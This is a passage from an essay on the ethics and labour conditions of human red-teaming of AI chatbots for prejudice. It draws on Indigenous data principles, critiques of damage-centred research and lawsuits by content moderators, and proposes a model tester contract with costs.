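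Three San communities in South Africa issued the *San Code of Research Ethics* (South African San Institute, 2017) in March 2017. Under the code, researchers should involve the San from the first idea to publication, acknowledge their contribution, keep promises to report back and discuss possible benefits in advance. According to the code, these benefits would be largely non-monetary, such as training, work as translators or assistants, and a role in doing the research. It adds that researchers often exaggerate their lack of resources to avoid giving anything.

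Researchers apply to the South African San Council for approval. If they break the code, the San can refuse to work with their whole institution and, in extreme cases, might publish their names in a "black book". The threat to the institution gives a researcher's colleagues a reason to check that she keeps her promises. The council cannot approve work outside South Africa, according to *Africa*, from TRUST, the European project that supported the drafting of the code.

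In The Conversation's *The San people of southern Africa*, an ethnographer who works with San communities is sceptical of such codes and contracts. Many San have never heard of them, researchers often cannot tell whom to ask, and a colleague met people who claimed to represent a community and wanted to decide whom she could interview. The ethnographer also objects to demands for immediate benefits, because basic research may take years to become useful. This objection applies less to a company that tests a product just before selling it.

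### OCAP and CARE

Other Indigenous rules concern data. First Nations in Canada collectively own the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession), which the First Nations Information Governance Centre (FNIGC) looks after and dates to 1998 (FNIGC, 2022). The definitions in the table below come from FNIGC's *Understanding OCAP®*, and the last column applies the principles to red-teaming.

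| Principle | Meaning for a First Nation | Nearest equivalent in red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | It owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information | A community's claim over results that describe it |
| Control | It may seek control over every stage of research that affects it | A say over the test, publication and later uses |
| Access | It can get information about itself wherever that is held | A right to see the results and the records behind them |
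| Possession | It has physical control of the data | Holding the transcripts, or choosing who does |

Possession makes ownership, control and access enforceable. Arizona State University could keep using the Havasupai's blood samples because it held them, and a developer with the only copy of the transcripts can likewise ignore a promise about access.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. They complement the FAIR principles, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (usable alongside other data) and reusable. FAIR covers the condition of the data, and CARE adds concern for the people the data describe and the purpose of using them. A public file of thousands of racist conversations with a chatbot could satisfy FAIR, but to satisfy CARE, its publisher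 would also have to show how the people insulted in it benefit and how they can control its use.

Both sets of principles were made for peoples who govern themselves or claim the right to. The University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data* describes Indigenous peoples and their "governing bodies" as exercising authority. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) restates that CARE's purpose is to uphold Indigenous rights, and puts local Indigenous rules first where they exist. It also notes interest in using CARE elsewhere. The UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* describes CARE's emphasis on benefit and control as relevant to other research.

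Ownership and control are hard to transfer to most of the groups that red-teaming concerns, because no one could take possession of data on behalf of, for example, all gay men. Access is easier to provide. A developer could give its results to several organisations and deposit the transcripts with an independent archive, which would refuse any use that the testers had not agreed to. The developer should not call this OCAP, because the archive would be enforcing an agreement with individuals, not recognising a people's right to govern its own information.

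### Credit and reporting back

Shared authorship gives people credit and some influence over what a paper claims. Co-authors see drafts, can dispute an interpretation and can list the publication when they apply for jobs. The 21 peer researchers in Sri Lanka were co-authors of the paper about their work. Someone who spent an hour rating answers has usually contributed too little to be an author, and adding her name to a paper she has not read would be tokenism. Researchers could instead offer her an acknowledgement or a reference for future employers.

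Companies can also offer credit to avoid paying people. Gillespie and colleagues report that AI companies compensate some outside experts with job opportunities, prestige or free use of their models "rather than dollars". Credit can also be dangerous, since thanking gay testers by name in a paper on homophobia reveals to their families and employers that they are gay. The San Code requires both acknowledgement and privacy "at all times". A collective name or a pseudonym could provide both, if each person chooses it.

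Reporting back means giving participants the findings in words they can use, ideally early enough for them to object before publication. According to the San Code, researchers frequently promise this and fail to do it. After a red-team exercise, the developer could tell testers which faults they found, which of these it fixed, and why it left the others unfixed. This would take little effort, and testers have no other way to find out.

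*The practical realities of giving back* (Wesner, Pyatt and Corbin, 2014) introduces accounts by researchers who created jobs, wrote grant applications, campaigned or taught in return for people's help. Some of these researchers thought staying in touch mattered most. A developer could pay for a disability charity to hire its own technical adviser, who would still be useful after the test. Free use of the chatbot would be a worse gift, because it also advertises the product.

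### Tuck's argument against recording damage

Rules about ownership and credit rest on the assumption that the research is worth doing. In *Suspending Damage*, Eve Tuck (2009) questions that assumption for much of the research on Native, urban and other disenfranchised communities. She calls research "damage-centered" if it documents a community's pain in order to win some kind of repair. Her criticism includes well-meaning research that communities join willingly because they expect something in return, and abusive studies are not her main concern.

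Tuck thinks this expectation comes from the courtroom, where a lawyer proves an injury to obtain compensation. In the 1940s the psychologists Kenneth and Mamie Clark found that Black children aged three to five preferred white dolls to black ones. The lawyer Thurgood Marshall used their findings as evidence of injury when he argued against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*, and he compared his task to proving the damage from a car accident.

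She objects that the repair may never arrive, while the description of the community as broken remains. Researchers may begin with the history that caused the harm, but that context tends to disappear, and readers then see only poverty, illness or failure. The description can also leave out anything that does not fit it. For example, an earlier version of the doll study found that Black children preferred black dolls by the age of seven, and that young white children preferred them too.

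Tuck proposes "desire-based" research, which records people's hopes, choices and contradictions as well as their losses. She worked with a youth participatory action research group in New York on the GED, a substitute for a high-school diploma. Earlier studies had treated the GED as nearly worthless, which made the young people who chose it look foolish. The group found that schools were encouraging some students to leave and take the GED because they expected them to fail, and that students valued it as a way out of schools that humiliated them. Tuck insists that desire-based research does not deny pain. She asks communities to consider a moratorium on damage-centred research while they decide what research can do for them and write their own rules for it.

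Tuck argues from examples and does not count how often the promised repair fails to happen. She acknowledges the impact of the historic victory in *Brown* and accepts that damage-centred research once had its place. The young Ugandans with HIV also documented poor services and helped to change them. The promise is therefore sometimes kept, but researchers should have to say who they expect to act on their evidence and why.

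### Refusing research

In *R-Words*, Tuck and Yang (2014) argue that researchers invite oppressed people to speak mainly about their pain, that universities do not deserve some kinds of knowledge, and that research may not be what a community needs. Yang had taught writing to Southeast Asian refugees, whose teachers encouraged them to write about themselves as victims and treated what they wrote as their authentic voice. Applicants to the Korean red-teaming study also had to offer a painful story to be considered, though the researchers had a practical reason for asking for one.

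For Tuck and Yang, refusal can mean turning down a project, or taking part but holding something back. A Muslim tester could say that an answer is prejudiced without recounting the childhood incident that taught her to recognise the prejudice. A community might keep quiet about a coded insult that few outsiders know, because adding it to a dataset could help spread it. Tuck and Yang also want power to be scrutinised, so an organisation could refuse to supply testers until a developer explained what it had done about the faults that earlier testers reported.

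Refusing may harm members of the community who had no part in the decision, because the fault may stay in the model. Refusing makes most sense when a developer has ignored earlier findings or could find the same fault by automated means.

### A test that produces only a record

Suppose 20 gay men spend an afternoon trying to get homophobic answers from a chatbot. The developer records 200 such answers and releases the model unchanged. Tuck's criticism seems to fit this case closely, since the men exposed themselves to contempt in the hope of a repair that the developer never made. They are also in a weaker position than Marshall's clients. Marshall chose what evidence to put before an independent court that could order a remedy, whereas the developer collects the evidence, judges it and decides what to do about the faults in its own model.

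The file of transcripts is evidence about the chatbot, and it need not portray gay men as broken. Tuck and Yang want more scrutiny of powerful institutions, and a record of a company's product insulting people could provide it. The file becomes damage-centred when it includes the testers' memories or dwells on their distress. A developer should record those only when it needs them to protect the testers or understand a fault, and should store them separately from the transcripts.

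Testers have to produce the insults they are testing for. Tuck describes a museum exhibition of racist advertising and says she is reluctant to repeat what it showed, because refuting a stereotype means saying it aloud. Testers face the same problem 200 times in an afternoon. The repetition may be worthwhile if the record goes to regulators, customers or campaigners who can put pressure on the developer, but good pay does not make up for it if no one acts on the record.

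### Whether testing leads to change

Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems that red teams find are ever fixed, and that companies have little incentive to disclose what their red teams do. This makes it hard to tell testers honestly what their work is likely to achieve. Even the rubrics from Johnson and colleagues' workshops could only be used to measure an improvement in an image generator, not to cause it.

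A convincing report of a fix would compare the model before and after. Developers should keep some prompts out of training and use them only for the final check. Suppose 40 of the testers' 100 prompts produced prejudiced answers before the change and only 5 did afterwards. If the same testers then wrote 100 new prompts and 32 of them produced prejudiced answers, the model would mostly have learned to recognise the old prompts. Developers should also report how the model answers ordinary questions about the group, because a chatbot that refused to discuss gay people at all would pass the test but serve gay users badly.

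In *Who benefits from "inclusion" in Generative AI?* (2024), Dalal, Hall and Johnson argue that organisers are not explicit enough about what marginalised people may gain or lose by taking part in evaluations. They use an imagined project to list the barriers between participation and its promised benefits. In red-teaming, for example, the developer has to accept a finding, decide to fix it, find a fix that works and keep it in later models, and members of the community have to use the product. An organiser who says that testing "will make AI safer for disabled people" leaves out all five steps. If each step had a 70% chance of happening, independently of the others, the community would have about a 17% chance of benefiting (0.7⁵).

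One response is to let communities run the tests. *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), a study from Queer in AI, an organisation of queer people who work in the field, asked workshop participants to criticise and redesign bias bounties, which reward people for finding prejudice in a system. They questioned who owned the bounties, what incentives they created and whether they worked. The study recommends that communities own the bounties and that developers involve communities in creating the systems. A workshop cannot establish what queer people in general want. Community ownership would not remove the problems of paying by success, but it would let the community keep the findings and publish them if the developer did nothing.

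### Confidentiality and disclosure

Developers have reasons to keep findings secret. If testers publish a fault before the developer has fixed it, other people can exploit it. People can reuse harmful prompts, sometimes against other companies' models. Transcripts may also reveal trade secrets, such as how an unreleased model behaves or how a filter works.

How much secrecy these reasons justify depends on the case. The concern about trade secrets is weak when testers used the same chat window as the public. The risk that others will reuse the attacks is more serious, but it applies to their wording and much less to the fact that a model gives demeaning advice to blind people. An unfixed fault justifies delaying publication, but users also have an interest in knowing about it while it can still hurt them.

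Delayed disclosure gives the developer time to make repairs. Security researchers commonly tell a company about a flaw and publish the details after an agreed period, often 90 days. The deadline matters more for prejudice than for security flaws. A programmer can often fix a security flaw completely, but a model may go on producing a stereotype in new forms, so if publication had to wait for a complete fix, the developer could delay it indefinitely. After 90 days the prompts may still work on other models, so a delay alone does not prevent people from reusing them.

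A developer could publish a summary that leaves out the prompts but gives the groups it tested for, the number of attempts, how often each kind of fault occurred, what it changed and which faults remained. It could do this soon after the test without giving anyone a ready-made attack. But outsiders would have to trust the summary. The developer could combine pity, mockery and threats in one category, or report an average that hid a much higher rate for one group.

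The two approaches work better together. A developer could publish a summary when it releases the model and a fuller account, with examples but without the most reusable prompts, on a fixed date a few months later. Meanwhile, an independent reviewer the community trusts could read the full transcripts and say publicly whether the summary was fair. The testers should see the summary before anyone else, so that they do not learn the company's conclusions about people like them from a press release.

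## A red-team contract with these safeguards

A promise of pay, counselling or publication protects a tester only if she knows who made it and can hold them to it. It is often unclear who made the promise, because the company whose model she tests may not be the company that hired her.

### Developers, vendors and testers

Developers that want many testers often go through a vendor, a company that finds the workers, gives them tasks and pays them. Anthropic, for example, gets some of its training data from data-labelling services and paid contractors, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. It also uses outside platforms to find people for adversarial testing. Under its policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic will work only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" and are committed to safe workplaces.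 The platforms agree by contract to follow Anthropic's standards for workers' wellbeing, but the policy does not specify them.

The tester signs a separate contract with the vendor. Under the terms of HumanSignal, a data-labelling company, anyone who signs up or completes a task accepts the status of independent contractor. In many countries, independent contractors have no right to a minimum wage or sick pay, so the tester depends on whatever the vendor has promised. Appen, another vendor, pledges in its *Crowd Code of Ethics* to "strive to provide above minimum wage compensation". This promises only an effort, so a worker could hardly sue if the pay fell short.

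OpenAI's staff have been more open about the risks. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) accept that red teaming can cause psychological harm and find this especially concerning for people from marginalised groups. They call mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent "crucial". But they do not give a rate of pay or a procedure for providing care, so the paper contains no commitment that a tester could enforce.

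In this chain, the vendor owes the tester her pay because she accepted its terms. It is less clear who must provide her care. Nor is either company clearly responsible for informing her, since the developer knows what its model produces but the vendor usually describes the job to applicants. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have studied the risks of such work far more than how workers are told about them.

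In general, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, unless they meant to give someone else that right. A tester who did not sign the agreement between Anthropic and a vendor, and has never seen the wellbeing standards, would struggle to sue either company for ignoring them.

### Lawsuits by contracted workers

Several recent lawsuits concern whether a company can avoid responsibility for workers employed by its contractors. In Kenya, moderators who reviewed violent Facebook and Instagram posts for Sama, an outsourcing firm, say the work caused lasting psychological harm. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) describes their legal fight as a test of whether Meta, which owns both platforms, can avoid responsibility because it never formally employed them. According to *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni), 30 former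 moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama, an average of 120 million each.

TikTok settled a similar case with a moderator hired by its contractors (Bloomberg Law, *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator*, 2025). The terms are secret, and the settlement did not resolve whether TikTok had owed him a duty of care.

The work described in claims against Scale AI, an American vendor, is closer to red-teaming. *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit* (Morgante, 2025) reports that contract workers sued Scale and two other firms in January 2025, alleging that the firms had not accurately disclosed how disturbing the work was. The injuries they claim include depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and moral injury, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability*. Some workers say they had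 to write prompts about violence and abuse, much as a red-team attacker might, without adequate psychological safeguards.

Computerworld's *Scale AI under fire in suit filed by former worker* describes a complaint alleging that Scale did not pay a worker for reading project guidelines, asking for clarification or attending required training. Scale disputed the wage claims against it but later settled. A San Francisco court has given preliminary approval to a fund for people who worked for the company in California between December 2020 and February 2026, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, an article by the law firm King & Siegel. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America, lists unpaid training and the absence of mental health protections among the problems of American data workers more broadly.

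Unpaid hours are easier to prove than a psychological injury because a court can count them. A contract should therefore entitle a tester to a fixed amount of care, such as a set number of counselling sessions, without requiring her to prove what caused her distress.

### Rules about models and rules about testers

Most AI rules that mention red-teaming concern the model rather than the people who test it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply, including by giving outside evaluators access to their models. Companies that sign the code agree not to retaliate against people who report serious risks to the authorities, but it doesn't set pay rates or session limits for testers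 or require companies to offer them counselling.

In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a generative AI profile, a voluntary list of risks and suggested actions. Its suggestions include recruiting diverse red teams and letting evaluation participants withdraw consent to later uses of their data. A tester cannot sue a developer for ignoring these suggestions.

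Even binding rules may achieve little if regulators pursue only the worst offenders. An engineer at a Chinese e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that her employer aimed to be the second least compliant company on AI safety, because that was enough to avoid attention.

Duties to testers come mainly from labour law. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. It covers companies that organise paid work through a website or app and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. If the facts suggest that such a platform controls a worker, the law presumes she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also give workers a way to communicate privately with one another. Countries must ensure that people hired through an intermediary have the same protection as those the platform hires directly.

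The directive also bars a platform's automated systems from inferring a worker's ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation, and from processing data about her emotional state. A platform running identity-matched testing therefore could not use software to guess from workers' browsing which of them are gay, or to watch testers for distress. But the directive protects only people who work in the EU, and a developer that recruits 24 people by email and manages them without automated systems is probably not a platform.

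American law protects most private-sector employees who discuss their pay and conditions with one another, but not independent contractors. Many testers can therefore secure that freedom only through their contract.

### The contract, clause by clause

Suppose a developer wants 24 blind people to test a chatbot for prejudice against blind people. A lawyer would have to adapt the plain-language draft below to each country. The tester, the vendor, the developer and an organisation of blind people all sign it, so any of them can enforce it. "We" means the developer and the vendor. Each is liable for everything the two owe, so the tester can claim all of it from either one.

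> *Scope.* You will test version 5 of the chatbot, with its safety filters on, for written prejudice against blind people. The attached summary describes the worst and the most common answers in our pilot. If we want to change the model, the filters, the subject or the kind of material, we will describe the change and ask you again. You may say no and keep your full fee.

The tester can enforce most of this herself by refusing. But the developer could evade it by defining the scope so broadly, for example as "harmful content", that nothing counts as a change, or by replacing the model without telling anyone. Ahmad and colleagues note that models often change after release and that developers might give testers early versions without safeguards. The session log should record the exact version and whether its filters were on, and the organisation should have the right to inspect the log.

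> *Your role.* You choose whether to judge answers, write attacks or do both, and you may change your mind. The fee is the same whatever you choose, and we will not ask for your reasons. If too few people choose to write attacks, we will use software or skip that part of the test.

A developer could follow this wording and still reward attackers by inviting only them back. A single tester would struggle to prove this. The organisation could notice it if the developer had to report how many judges and attackers it had invited to the next test, though with only 24 people an imbalance might be due to chance.

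> *Stopping.* You may stop at any time without giving a reason. Once you have attended the first training meeting, we owe you the fee for all 12 hours, whether or not you continue. Before that meeting we will deposit the money with an independent payment service, which will pay you by the date below. We will make no deductions.

The deposit matters more than the right to sue, since few people would go to court over $480. A vendor could evade the clause by offering a separate contract for each 45-minute session, so that "the full fee" meant only the fee for that session. The contract should therefore cover the whole series. The ban on deductions also prevents a vendor from using a low quality score to cut the fee of someone who stopped.

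Someone could attend the first meeting and leave with $480. The developer could not tell this person from one who had stopped because of distress, and asking for reasons would defeat the purpose of letting people leave without explaining why. The developer has to accept the loss, which would be at most $960 if two of the 24 did this.

> *Care afterwards.* A counsellor who does not work for us will contact you a week after your last testing session and again a month after it. If you ask within a year, we will pay for up to eight sessions with a counsellor of your choice. You do not have to prove that the testing caused your distress. The developer owes you this care even if the vendor closes or loses its contract.

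The last sentence addresses the risk that a vendor loses a contract and cannot pay for counselling, which its former workers may have no other way to get. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing its contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Pendse and colleagues cite a content moderator without adequate health insurance who had to ask the company's full-time employees for money to see her psychiatrist.

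A tester could sue for an unpaid counselling bill as an ordinary debt. But a developer could still make the care hard to use by approving requests slowly or by requiring testers to pay upfront and claim the money back, which some can't afford. The developer should give the independent counsellor a fund to pay colleagues directly, and should receive only the number of sessions used, without names.

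> *Your data.* We may use your transcripts to find and fix faults in this chatbot. We will ask you separately before we train another model on them, share them or publish them, and your pay does not depend on your answers. These rules also cover any prompts that we or our software make from yours. We will not train any model on a transcript until 30 days after the session.

Developers can turn one tester's prompt into many. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI had GPT-4 write new prompts based on those that testers had written for DALL-E 3, an image generator. Unless the contract covers these new prompts, a developer could delete a tester's original and keep the variations.

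The tester cannot see what a developer trains on, so the contract could give the organisation the right to appoint an auditor to check. In the EU, a tester can also complain to a data-protection authority. The privacy group noyb filed five such complaints against Scale in October 2026 (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*). Noyb alleges that Scale's Outlier platform unlawfully tracked workers, used invasive biometric checks and failed to honour workers' right to see their data. The vendor may therefore hold sensitive information that never appears in a transcript, so the auditor should examine its records too.

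> *Confidentiality.* Until the date below, you will keep secret the exact attacks you used and anything we told you about an unreleased product. You may always tell anyone about your pay, hours, treatment and health, including how the work affected you and what kind of material you saw. You may tell a doctor, counsellor, lawyer, union or regulator anything you need to, even if it is otherwise secret. If another agreement with us conflicts with this clause, this clause applies.

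A tester may need the third sentence to get proper treatment, since she cannot explain to a counsellor why an answer upset her without describing the answer. If the developer sued her for speaking, she could cite this clause in her defence. The last sentence guards against the standard non-disclosure agreement that a vendor's website may ask her to accept when she logs in.

The developer could still quietly stop hiring testers who speak out, and a single tester could seldom prove it. Pendse and colleagues propose an organisation for red-teamers from every company, modelled on the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA. It could bargain for minimum debriefing time and help contract workers get health insurance. It could also collect reports of blacklisting, which would make it more likely than any one tester to notice a pattern.

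> *Our answer to your findings.* Before testing starts, we will name the person responsible for acting on the results and say how much staff time we have set aside. Within 60 days of the last session, we will tell you and the organisation which kinds of fault we have fixed, which we will fix and by when, and which we will leave and why. If we miss that deadline, the organisation may publish its own summary.

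*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues) recommends having the staff and resources in place before red-teaming begins, because finding faults is not useful without a plan to address them. If the developer misses the deadline, the organisation can act without going to court.

A developer could meet the deadline without addressing the problem by replying that the model's answer broke none of its policies. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a key challenge after testing is deciding which findings existing policies cover, and whether to write a new policy for the rest. The developer should list separately the findings that its policies don't cover, so that the organisation can argue for a new policy.

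A developer could also end the test before testers find anything worse. A contracted red-teamer told Ren and colleagues that his team had paused the sensors feeding an AI weather system, and that leaders later ordered the attacks to stop. If a developer ends a test early, the 60 days should run from that date.

> *Complaints.* You or the organisation may complain to an adjudicator whom the organisation and the developer chose together. The developer pays her in advance for a fixed term. She will decide within 14 days and can order us to pay you, provide care or pause the test. We will obey her decision. You may still go to court.

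If the developer disobeyed the adjudicator, the tester could sue it for breaking its promise to obey, which is simpler than proving the original complaint. Vendors could undermine this right with terms that send disputes to private arbitration or forbid workers to sue as a group, so this contract has to override such terms. The organisation needs an equal say in choosing the adjudicator's successor, because an adjudicator who hoped for another appointment might favour the developer.

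A complaint can reveal who made it, especially if only two testers chose to write attacks. The organisation could complain on the tester's behalf and describe the problem without naming them. Pendse and colleagues also suggest employing ombudspeople, as some newsrooms do, to notice distress and direct people to help. A developer could employ one too, but that employee should not rule on complaints against the developer.

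### What the contract would cost

Every figure in this example is an assumption. The 24 testers earn $40 an hour. Each does six 45-minute sessions, or 4.5 hours of testing, and spends another 7.5 hours on training, recovery, meetings and follow-up.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 24 people × 4.5 hours × $40 | $4,320 |
| Training, recovery, meetings and follow-up | 24 people × 7.5 hours × $40 | $7,200 |
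| Counsellor | 20 hours at $100 | $2,000 |
| Community organisation | Fixed fee | $5,000 |
| Total | | $18,520 |

Paying for all 12 hours costs $11,520. If the developer required the same 12 hours but paid only for testing, it would spend $4,320, and each tester's effective hourly rate would fall from $40 to $15.

The total leaves out the vendor's fee, payroll taxes, the adjudicator, the auditor, the developer's staff and most of the counselling that testers might need afterwards. A quarter of the participants in the Korean study had reactions that worried the researchers. If a quarter of these 24 testers each used four sessions at $100, the bill would be $2,400, which is more than the budget for the counsellor. If all 24 used the maximum of eight sessions, it would be $19,200. That is very unlikely, but the developer needs a reserve or insurance because the clause won't help testers if the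 money runs out.

This is more than four times the cost of the testing alone, which a developer could object to, but the sum is small for a large company. Scale's $12.5 million settlement would pay for about 675 such tests. The settlement covers several years of wage claims by many workers, so it does not show what one badly run test would cost.

The objection is more serious for a university or charity. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that organisations with few resources may be unable to do this kind of red-teaming at scale. With $4,320, such an organisation could pay nine testers for all 12 hours, before paying for a counsellor or a community partner. It would get 40.5 hours of testing instead of 108, from a narrower range of people, and would probably miss some faults. It could save more by asking testers only to judge answers that software had provoked, or by sharing a counsellor and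 adjudicator with other organisations. If it still could not afford the contract, it should run a smaller test rather than ask testers to make up the difference with unpaid time.

### Speed

The 24 testers could do all their testing in one day. If they did two sessions a week, it would take three weeks, an awkward delay for a developer that tests just before release.

A developer could avoid much of the delay by keeping a standing panel of testers. They would sign the contract and complete their training months before a release, then confirm that they accepted the scope of each new test. The developer could make other repairs during the 30-day wait before training the model on transcripts.

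For a last-minute change, software could rerun the prompts from earlier tests on the chatbot, and a few panel members could judge the answers. A developer with only two days before release could not follow the contract in full. It should then test with software and its own staff, and state publicly that no blind people tested the final version.

### Comparing one test with another

Testers who can change roles, refuse a new subject or stop early will not all do the same work, so two models may not be tested equally. This could mislead a developer that counts harmful answers but not attempts. Suppose testers make all 100 planned attempts on model A and get 30 harmful answers. On model B, several testers stop early because the answers are worse, so the group makes only 60 attempts and gets 24 harmful answers. Model B's total is lower even though 40% of attempts on it produced harmful answers,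 compared with 30% on model A.

Even the rate may make model B look safer than it is if the testers who stopped were the best at provoking harmful answers. The developer should therefore report how many attempts it planned, how many attempts testers made and how many testers stopped, and should never count an unfinished attempt as a safe answer.

Fixed prompts offer a better comparison. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe HarmBench, a set of about 2,400 test cases based on a standard list of harms. Software can put the same cases to every model, but the cases will miss any prejudice that is not on the list. A developer could use a fixed set to compare models and open-ended sessions to find new faults. Panel members would judge the answers to the fixed set without knowing which model had produced them. The developer should not present the open-ended results as a ranking, because the testers'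 freedom in those sessions makes the results hard to compare.

### Independence

Ahmad and colleagues value outside testers partly because they reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. A community organisation that takes $5,000 from a developer may hesitate to criticise it, especially if it hopes for another fee next year. Payment in advance helps because the developer cannot withhold the money after a bad result. The organisation should also disclose the amount and keep the right to publish its findings. These measures would not be enough if developers supplied half the organisation's income. Several developers could pay into a common fund that someone else managed, but an organisation that depended on the whole industry might still be reluctant to say that a product should not exist.

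Refusing the money would not guarantee independence either, because an unpaid organisation may lack the staff to read the results. Hiring an outside company also does not guarantee it. A red-teamer at one such company told Ren and colleagues that his boss had hinted the team should let the system's defenders win, to avoid trouble later.

Testers can also lose their independence from one another. If they discuss an answer before they rate it, a confident person may sway the rest, and five matching ratings may reflect one person's opinion. The developer can prevent this by asking testers to submit their ratings before they discuss particular answers. They would still be free to talk at any time about their pay, their health and how the work was affecting them.
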